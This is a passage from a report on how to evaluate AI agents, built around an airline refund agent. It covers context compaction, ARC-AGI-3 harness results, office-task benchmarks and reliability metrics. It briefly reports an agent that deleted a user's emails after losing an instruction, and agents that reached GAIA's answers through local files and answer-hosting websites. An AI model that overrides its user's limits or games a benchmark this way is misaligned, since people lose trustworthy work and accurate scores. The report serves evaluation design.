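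The tasks are synthetic, and the models are old and mostly small. They include Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and only one of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, dates from 2025. In the fourth task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at 2 and 4 links, 67% of the time at 8 and 27% at 16. The success rates on this task are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 15 runs. Qwen2.5-7B's apparent improvement from 7% at 4 links to 33% at 16 may therefore be noise.

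Mittal's projections for real work are wrong. The paper reports an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on an 8-step task, supposedly from the dependent-steps formula. That formula gives 0.61^8, which is 2%. Success of 42% over 8 steps would require about 90% per step, and the paper's 24% over 100 steps would require 98.6%, so no single rate fits both projections. Averaging very good and very bad models together could produce numbers like these, but we could infer little about any particular agent from such an average.

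### What compaction can lose

Compaction can also fail outright without anyone noticing. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes training an agent to carry out long jobs by typing commands into a computer. In one campaign, the harness requested summaries that were too long for the available space, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The harness used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs reached their time limit.

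This was a configuration error in one project, so we can't infer from the 98.3% how often compaction fails elsewhere. Builders should be concerned that training continued and kept producing results that looked usable. An airline's harness should record whether each summary succeeded, how long it is and what it replaced, and raise an alarm when it falls back on a fragment.

Counting turns alone would not have revealed the problem. In the main training run of the same project, turns roughly doubled, from 10.4 to about 20.7, while the score on a separate test rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, so the extra turns seem to have been useful. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what remains in the agent's context after compaction before trying to discourage long runs.

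Losing a restriction can do more harm than losing a result. An agent that no longer has a reservation ID can look it up again, but nothing prompts it to look for a missing restriction. According to an unverified account from February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents, deleted emails after compaction dropped its user's instruction. The account is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the airline could easily have the same problem. Suppose the school's organiser writes at the start, "Don't cancel anything until the head teacher agrees." If a summary lists nine bookings and their refunds but omits that sentence, the agent can cancel all nine without contradicting anything in its context. The harness can prevent this by resending such restrictions with every call.

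### Varying one cause at a time

The airline can reuse the 200 refund cases from its paired test. Each version below ends with the same kind of refund decision, but the agent has a different record when it makes that decision.

| Version | What the agent works from | Compare with | A fall in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | The policy, the booking and the request | | |
| Long, neutral | The same, plus 50,000 tokens of irrelevant text | Short | Length |
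| Long, misleading | The same, plus 50,000 tokens of other refunds, some under the old rule and one miscalculated | Long, neutral | Distracting content |
| More steps | A group refund with five times as many dependent steps, in a context of the same total length | Long, neutral | Number of steps |
| Compacted | The long, misleading record after the harness has summarised it | The same record with a complete summary | Lost information |

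Some details decide whether the comparisons are fair:

1. Use ordinary text as the neutral filler, such as the airline's rules on pets and baggage. A model may react strangely to 50,000 blank spaces, which no real record contains.

2. Put the policy and the booking in the same places in both long versions. Otherwise a fall might be due to their position.

3. Work out how much decline to expect from the extra steps. An agent with 99.5% step accuracy should complete 90% of 20-step refunds and 61% of 100-step ones. If it completes about 61%, errors are simply compounding. If it completes only 40%, its later steps are less accurate than its earlier ones. To confirm this, start the agent at step 80 with a correct record and score only the next step.

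4. Have a person write the complete summaries for a sample of cases, including every fact and restriction that the agent will need. If the agent succeeds with these but fails with the harness's summaries, the harness is losing information. If it fails with both, the cause lies elsewhere.

5. Put a restriction in the first message, force a compaction, and check whether the agent still obeys it. Sixty runs are enough to expose a bad summariser, but an airline needs far more before it lets the agent cancel bookings.

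The airline should also run some complete long jobs, with real messages and whatever compaction they trigger. If length, distraction and lost information lower the score by 1, 4 and 3 points separately, but the score on the complete job falls by 25 points more than its extra steps can explain, the causes are reinforcing each other. For example, a misread fare may do little harm while the original booking is in the context, but a great deal of harm once a summary has kept only the wrong figure.

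### Signs in an agent's record

When a deployed agent fails, its builder can often tell from its record which cause to investigate first. The builder can then test that cause by changing one thing and rerunning the job several times from the point of the change.

| What the record shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states the right facts, then draws the wrong conclusion or claims that a fact is missing | Length | Put the same facts in a new, short context |
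| It reuses its own earlier mistake or another customer's details | Distracting content | Remove the misleading entry |
| It gives up or answers doubtfully with plenty of turns left | Accumulated failed attempts | Replace the failed attempts with a one-line note |
| One slip occurs, and every later step follows correctly from the wrong value | Number of dependent steps | Correct that value |
| Its behaviour changes just after a summary: it asks for the reservation ID again or ignores a restriction | Lost information | Restore the missing item |

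Repeated work is harder to interpret because it can have different causes. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of programming agents that reread files and repeated failed tool calls as their conversations grew. The agents in the *T1* project repeated work because they no longer had a record of it. The builder needs to check whether the earlier result was still in the context when the agent repeated the step. If it was, the length of the context or distraction is the more likely cause, and if it wasn't, compaction probably removed it.

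That check is possible only if the harness saves exactly what it sent to the model at each step. Many logs keep the full conversation instead, which no longer matches what the model receives after a compaction. Someone who reads the full log will see the organiser's instruction at the top and conclude that the agent ignored it, even though the model no longer had it.

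## Testing the agent in an environment it has not seen

In the tests so far, the agent's context has contained either the rules or the evidence for them. Now suppose the airline replaces its booking system, with one undocumented change to the cancellation tool. The "amount" field, which used to hold the sum to refund, now holds the sum the airline keeps. If the agent still enters 340 for the customer who is due $340 of her $420, she will get back only $80.

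A careful agent can discover this safely if the system has a preview function, which shows what a request would do without carrying it out. The agent previews the cancellation with 340 in the field and sees a refund of $80. The field may hold the amount kept, since $420 less $340 is $80, or the system may be ignoring the entry and showing the two $40 charges. The agent can find out by previewing again with 80. The refund will stay at $80 if the system ignores the entry, but will change to $340 if the field holds the amount kept, in which case the agent can send the real request.

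With no help from any document, the agent had to explore, form a guess, think of a test that could prove the guess wrong, and plan its next action based on the result.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known test of these abilities is *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of 135 small computer games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply with an action. At each turn it receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and it responds by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing its last move or selecting a cell. The grid does not change while the model is thinking.

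The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so little stored knowledge helps beyond basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game works. *VISTA* (2026) explains that later levels keep the same mechanics but add new objects and constraints, so a player has to remember what it has learned and keep revising it.

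The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needed. If a typical successful person completed a level in *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the agent's score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the score.

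A single percentage is hard to interpret. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches people on three levels and then gets stuck scores 40% without finishing the game. Very low scores are clearer. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human number of actions, so any completed level scores about 4% or more. A total below 1% therefore means the agent failed nearly every level.

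ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on tests in which ten members of the public tried each game. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

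When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 hidden games ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than humans on 96% of levels.

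Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November. These scores are so close to Astra's 99.9% that they probably come from a similar harness, which would make comparing them with Astra's 62.7% misleading.

Many smaller models still can't play the interactive games. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scored 2.55% on them, though it scored 81.7% on the older *ARC-AGI-2*, which provides examples of a hidden rule and asks the model to apply it. Unless its harness caused the low score, the model can work out a rule from prepared evidence but can't gather the evidence itself. An airline that switches to a cheaper model could lose the ability to gather evidence without noticing any change on its ordinary refund tests.

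Astra, a successful agent, kept compact notes of its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When a more elaborate harness let it run programs, Astra wrote software for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what the game showed. *Schema* (2026) proposes building agents around this method, in which a program serves as the agent's guess about the environment.

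### What the two harnesses do differently

ARC Prize calls its two setups the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and compacts the record when it gets long.

OpenAI had already described the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

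ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One reading of these results is that Astra could already learn the games and lacked only a way to keep what it had learned. The adapter contains no information about the games, so it can't have supplied their rules or a strategy. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less than the 62.7% run with the Standard harness, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, as one would expect if the Standard harness made the model repeat work.

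TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposing view and gives the harness part of the credit. It points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The Standard harness does offer a form of memory, though, by letting the model keep notes, and choosing what to write down is a skill. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general human-level ability should manage with notes alone.

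Comparing the two OpenAI models helps show how much the harness could have contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, but it scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored over 96% on the hidden games, which are harder. Even if OpenAI's July setup differed somewhat from the adapter, most of that gap must come from the model. Better memory management let Astra use an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol had to a much smaller degree.

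A harness can raise scores far more when it contains knowledge of the games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, compared with 0.0% without it. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize treats this as evidence that hand-built strategies don't transfer to games their designers haven't seen. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

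The airline should test the model and harness together because it will deploy them together. It should also check whether the harness discards the model's reasoning between tool calls. If the agent works out what the "amount" field means but the harness discards that reasoning, the agent may mistakenly enter 340 on the next refund.

### Are the games still unfamiliar?

ARC Prize itself cautions that the games Astra played have a narrow format, with fixed mechanics and definite goals, and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". It doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level ability.

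The format has also been public since March 2026. Developers can't train on the hidden games, but they can make thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize thinks this happened with its earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colour code.

Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of puzzle games called Witness, found that Claude Opus 5 had improved less than its *ARC-AGI-3* score implied, The Decoder reports. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It had no evidence for them yet, so it had either guessed them correctly or remembered them. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the earlier Opus 4.8. This pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the results can't establish what Anthropic's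 training data contained.

### Office work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 realistic computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim through an old web portal. It has to follow a tutorial, read the right amount from untidy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and find missing employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

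The benchmark scores full completion and partial credit separately. A task counts as complete only if the final state passes every check, of which there are about 27 per task on average. Partial credit reflects the share of checks passed. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed about 13%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) later reported 21.2% completion and 53.3% partial credit for Qwen-CUA-Max, a model with more than a trillion weights.

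Completed tasks earn full credit, so they account for 20.6 of Opus 4.8's 54.8 points. On the tasks it failed, it earned about 43% of the credit on average. In an office, partly finished work may be worse than none. For example, an agent that cancels a customer's flight but never issues the refund leaves her without the flight or her money.

The agents dropped constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Their failures seldom came from being unable to operate the software. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. The hardest tasks included those that depended on hidden information and those that changed while the agent was working. An airline's agent faces both when a colleague changes a booking that the agent has already read.

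These results predate Astra and the other models that now score close to 100% on the games, and newer models may do much better. The official baselines mostly work by clicking and typing on the screen, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets its agent run commands without going through the screen, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### Does success in games carry over?

An agent's ability to master an unknown game might partly carry over to an airline's unknown booking system, because both require the agent to notice when a result differs from its prediction and to revise its guess.

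But the games lack most of the conditions that led to failures in *OSWorld 2.0*. No message arrives halfway through a game to change the goal, and the player has no user to consult. The player can often undo a move, and a wasted move only lowers the score. A game also shows when a level is complete, whereas the booking system accepts a wrong refund without showing an error.

A low game score doesn't mean that a model is useless in an office. GPT-5.5, an older model, scored only 0.4% on the games but completed about 13% of the office tasks, presumably because it was already familiar with much of the software. Neither ARC Prize's report on Astra nor OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 Sol tests whether a model with a high game score can cope with an unfamiliar office. A good study would run many models on both kinds of test, each in its usual harness, and check whether game scores predict success in an altered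 workplace better than ordinary benchmarks do. Until an airline has such evidence, it should treat a high game score as a reason to try a model, and then test the agent on a system like its own.

### Making an unseen booking system from a known one

The airline can start with a copy of its booking system that contains invented customers and is not connected to live bookings or payments. It then makes three versions, each adding to the changes in the one before. The milder changes resemble those that Rabanser and colleagues use to measure robustness.

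In every version, the customer is due the same $340, so any difference in results comes from the environment.

| Version | What changes | What the agent should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | Nothing | Cancel the booking and enter 340 | A fault unrelated to new surroundings |
| Renamed | "Cancel" becomes "release" and "basic economy" becomes "Lark"; the manual lists the new names | Follow the same steps under the new names | It relied on familiar names |
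| Reordered | The agent must also get a quote number before it cancels; the manual describes the new order | Request the quote, then release the booking | It followed its usual sequence |
| Changed rule | The "amount" field also now holds the sum the airline keeps, and no document mentions it | Preview, work out the rule and enter 80 | A refund of $80: it never checked what the tool does |

Several precautions make the results easier to trust:

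1. Give the agent a safe way to discover the changed rule, such as the preview function or a practice booking. Without one, success is luck, and the right response is to pass the case to staff. The airline should include a few cases like that and mark a handover as correct.

2. Run the old system's solution on each new version, using a simple script. If the script still produces a $340 refund in the changed version, the change has no effect and the test is too easy. ARC Prize applies a similar check for luck, and generally rejects levels that random play solves more than once in 10,000 attempts.

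3. Ask ten members of staff who haven't seen the new versions to try them. ARC Prize accepts a game if two people in ten can finish it, but the airline should want most of its staff to succeed. If they can't, the test may be unfair.

4. Score the final state of the database by the same essential requirements as in the paired test, and check that nothing else has changed.

5. Count the actions that alter a booking, and let the agent preview as often as it likes. A score like the one for the games would penalise an agent for checking before it acts.

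6. Run the changed version a second time with the missing rule added to the manual. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text games about discovering rules, makes the same comparison between play with and without the rules. Suppose the agent completes 91% of the reordered cases, 58% of the changed ones and 89% of the changed ones when the manual explains the rule. Then nearly all of the drop comes from failing to discover the rule, and better documentation would fix most of it. If the manual raised the score only to 62%, the agent would be failing to use a rule it had read.

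7. Give the agent five refunds in a row in the changed version. It should investigate the field during the first and handle the others directly. If the harness starts each customer with an empty context, the agent will have to rediscover the rule every time, and will sooner or later fail to.

8. Change something during the task in a portion of the cases. For example, after the agent has obtained its quote, the customer could write that one of the two passengers wants to travel after all.

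9. Keep some changes hidden from the people who build the harness. They might otherwise add an instruction to preview the "amount" field, which would fix this test and do nothing for the next surprise. One entrant in ARC Prize's 2026 competition likewise found that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the leaderboard, according to ARC Prize. A hidden version might cancel both flights of a round trip when the agent asks to cancel one, or record booking times in another time zone, which could put a customer on the wrong side of the 48-hour limit.

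The number of different changes tested matters more than the number of refunds. If the airline runs 200 refunds with the altered "amount" field, it learns a lot about that field but very little about how the agent would handle another undocumented change. By the 3/*n* rule, the agent would have to handle 60 unrelated changes in a row before the airline could conclude that it fails on fewer than about 5% of changes like them.

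## Measuring how consistent and predictable the agent is

An agent that handled a refund correctly in yesterday's test may get it wrong today, even with the same policy, booking and customer message. The airline has to run each test case several times to find out how much the results vary. It also has to ask the agent how confident it is each time, to check whether its stated confidence is higher when its answers are correct.

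### Running the same refund five times

Suppose the airline runs the agent on four refund cases, five times each. The last column shows a consistency score, which is 1 if all runs of a case have the same outcome and 0 if the outcomes split evenly.

| Case | Correct runs | Success rate *p* | (2*p* − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business class ticket | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Booked three hours ago | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
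| Basic economy, booked 45 hours ago | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Basic economy, flight cancelled by the airline | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The agent's accuracy is 75%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. The agent's pass@5 is 100% because it succeeded at least once on every case, and its pass^5 is 50% because it succeeded every time on only half of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k and pass^k as an upper and a lower bound on performance over repeated attempts.

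Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works. The airline's booking system accepts wrong refunds without an error, so nobody would know which of five attempts to keep. Each customer also gets only one attempt. Pass^k is therefore the better guide for the airline. It also distinguishes the two agents described at the start of the report, which each got 900 of 1,000 requests right. Agent A, which always failed on basic economy tickets, has a pass^5 of 90%, compared with 59% for Agent B, which failed at random.

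The names pass^k and pass@k are easy to confuse. *τ-bench*, the 2024 predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, introduced pass^k and found that GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25% on all eight. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) repeats the 25% as "pass@8", which can't be right, because pass@8 requires only one success in eight attempts and so can't be lower than the 61% for a single attempt.

Newer models still show a large gap between single-attempt and repeated success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, hospitality and car insurance, and judged them by the final state of the database. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time on a single attempt, and its pass^20 was 47.5%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. The difference between the two models grows from 9 points on a single attempt to 30 points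 on pass^20. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every workflow, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so most of its successes must come from workflows that it handles correctly nearly every time.

The same point explains why the airline can't calculate pass^k from average accuracy. In the four refund cases, 0.75^5 gives 24%, half the true figure. The airline has to estimate pass^k for each case and then average. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

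C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The shortcut 0.8^5 gives 33%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the shortcut is too high on average, because it counts some runs more than once as if they were fresh attempts.

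### Why identical runs differ

A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but runs can still differ. Small rounding differences in the hardware and the way a server groups requests from different users can change which token is most likely.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They ran three models with public weights on 500 programming tasks, using two harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation, and in one harness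 it cut the accuracy of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the record. In one pair at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

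A steady average can hide this kind of instability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 programming scenarios, and the standard deviation of the overall score was less than one point out of 100. Yet the agent passed only 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. An airline that tracked only the average would see a stable agent, even though half its customers could get different answers on different days.

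### Twelve measurements of reliability

In the fullest study of these properties, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton turned their four parts of reliability into twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA and the airline part of *τ-bench*. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found faults in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key.

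Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations typical of real users, changed date formats and field names in the tools, and gave tool calls a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks |
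| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of actions that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by its mean |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Changed formats | Accuracy with new formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
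| | Rephrasing | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident in the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
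| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rules |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that had one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. In the consistency score, the two metrics for actions together count as one metric. The predictability score uses only the Brier score. The overall score excludes safety because averaging could hide rare disasters.

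Calibration and discrimination measure different things. Suppose two agents each get 80% of refunds right. The first states 80% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline tell which refunds are wrong. The second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration score is only 0.90, because its figures should have been 100% and 0%, but its discrimination is perfect, so its confidence could help the airline choose which refunds to send to staff. Both qualities raise the Brier score, which is 0.84 for the first agent and 0.98 for the second.

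Older accounts of the study may give different consistency figures because the formula in the preprint was faulty. It gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs didn't all succeed or all fail, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, used the faulty formula's results when it reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%.

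For the final version, the researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers. A file on the agent's own machine contained the correct answer next to the question, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host its answers.

### What the 15 models scored

Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. By late November 2026 the tracker had no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the finding only covers models up to May 2026.

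Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The formula may also explain part of the pattern, because it scores an agent that always fails a task as highly as one that always succeeds. The least accurate agent on the tracker gets 16.7% of tasks right but scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14. An airline should therefore read outcome consistency alongside pass^k, which gives no credit for consistent failure.

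In the tool-fault test, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy, but the test was much gentler than its 20% fault rate implies. In the published pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so agents saw a fault on only about 2% of calls. An agent that made ten calls had roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing any fault. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a real outage of the booking system.

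Rephrasing reduced accuracy more. The median agent kept 87% of its accuracy, which would take an agent from 80% to about 70%. The drops were larger on GAIA's open questions than on *τ-bench*'s customer service tasks. In customer service, only a few sequences of tool calls make sense, which limits the effect of a slight misreading, whereas on an open question it can lead to a very different search. Noise also lowers these scores slightly. Because they are capped at 1, lucky runs can't cancel out unlucky ones, so even an agent unaffected by rephrasing would score slightly below 1 on average.

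Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination generally rose on *τ-bench*, perhaps because the simulated customer's reactions give an agent feedback on how it is doing, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, estimates roughly how often it fails, but its confidence barely distinguishes its successes from its failures. Its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

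Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on *τ-bench* was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund or charge. GPT-4o judged the violations, but according to the review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, nobody had established how reliable it was as a judge. The review also objects to equal weighting, since a wrong refund matters more to a financial company than an unpredictable computing bill.

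An agent can look less predictable than it is if the answer key is wrong. Nearly every agent scored higher on predictability on the 26 verified tasks than on all 50, because an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident when its answer is marked wrong. The airline should check its own answer key before it concludes that its agent is overconfident about the new refund rule.

### How much of the score is accuracy?

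Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics "independent of raw accuracy". For the Brier score, this isn't so. Take an agent that gets a share *a* of its tasks right, knows this, and states *a* as its confidence every time. Its average squared error is

*a*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)*a*² = *a*(1 − *a*)

because it misses by 1 − *a* when it succeeds and by *a* when it fails. Its Brier score is therefore 0.75 at 50% accuracy, 0.91 at 90% and 0.98 at 98%. At no point can it tell a success from a failure, yet its score for predictability keeps rising.

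Outcome consistency is also linked to accuracy. If an agent's accuracy is *a*, its average outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², however its failures are distributed. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.64 at 90%. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, raising that chance from 50% to 90% adds about 0.07 to its overall reliability through outcome consistency and 0.05 through the Brier score. The total, 0.12, is two-thirds of the difference in overall reliability between the best and worst agents on the tracker.

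The review on PREreview includes a request for an analysis of how the metrics correlate, and a simple version can be done with the tracker's published scores. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with the Brier score and 0.92 with overall reliability, but only 0.53 with discrimination, 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Some of the overlap may be real, since a better model may also be better at evaluating its own work. But an overall score that follows accuracy this closely adds little to it, and the separate metrics are more informative.

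A fairer test of an agent's confidence ratings is whether they score better than stating the agent's overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The most accurate agent scored 0.81 with its own ratings, but would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% every time. At least 12 of the 15 agents score lower with their own ratings than with a constant answer. An airline using such an agent would make better predictions from its measured accuracy alone than from its confidence ratings. To check this, the airline can divide the average squared error of the agent's ratings by *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the agent's accuracy. A result below 1 means that the ratings add information, and the result for the 80% agent is about 1.2.

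The overlap doesn't undermine the study's main finding, because it pushes reliability up as accuracy rises. If anything, everything other than accuracy improved less than the overall score did. But the flat trend partly reflects the scale, because robustness makes up a third of the score and was close to its maximum for many agents from the beginning.

### Would a capable enough agent make this unnecessary?

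An airline whose agent is 90% accurate still needs to know whether it can predict which cases the agent will get wrong and send them to staff, or whether the agent could fail on any case. Some people think reliability needs no separate attention because it will improve with capability until an agent never fails. Such an agent would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant to current ones.

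Some evidence supports the objection more than they admit in their reply. Milletarì and Kundu tested the open-weight model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on business workflows. Its average success rate rose by between 4 and 15 points in all five areas tested, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training had mostly turned tasks the model sometimes completed into tasks it usually completed, so the gain in accuracy was largely a gain in consistency. Bjarnason and colleagues found a similar pattern between models. The weaker DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts, while the stronger Devstral-2, which was run in a different harness, solved 63.5% and 49.1%.

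The objection is weakest for discrimination, because higher accuracy doesn't automatically improve it. An agent can reach 99% accuracy without being able to identify the 1% it gets wrong. Training can also improve some tasks while making others worse. In the booking area, 62 of the 104 tasks that Milletarì and Kundu tracked went better after the training, but 24 went worse. Some of those changes were due to chance, but an airline that upgrades its agent because the average went up could still find that the agent handles one kind of refund less reliably.

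The disagreement also depends on how much accuracy is enough. Rabanser and colleagues think reliability would stop being a separate concern in high-stakes work once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They concede that a straight line through their results would reach 100% reliability in three years, but they don't think a straight line is the right model.

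The airline's target for ordinary refunds was 99.8%. An agent that reached this rate could fail at random without causing the airline much trouble, so the objection would hold for those refunds, but not for wrongly cancelled flights home, where the airline accepts only one failure in 300,000 requests. Even an agent with 99.999% accuracy would fail three times as often as that. No model in the Princeton study came close to either target, so the airline still has to measure how consistent and predictable its agent is.

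### How many runs are enough

Repeating a case tells the airline more about that case and nothing about the requests it left out. Milletarì and Kundu express this as two sources of error. With *M* cases and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

*τ*²/*M* + *q*/(*NM*)

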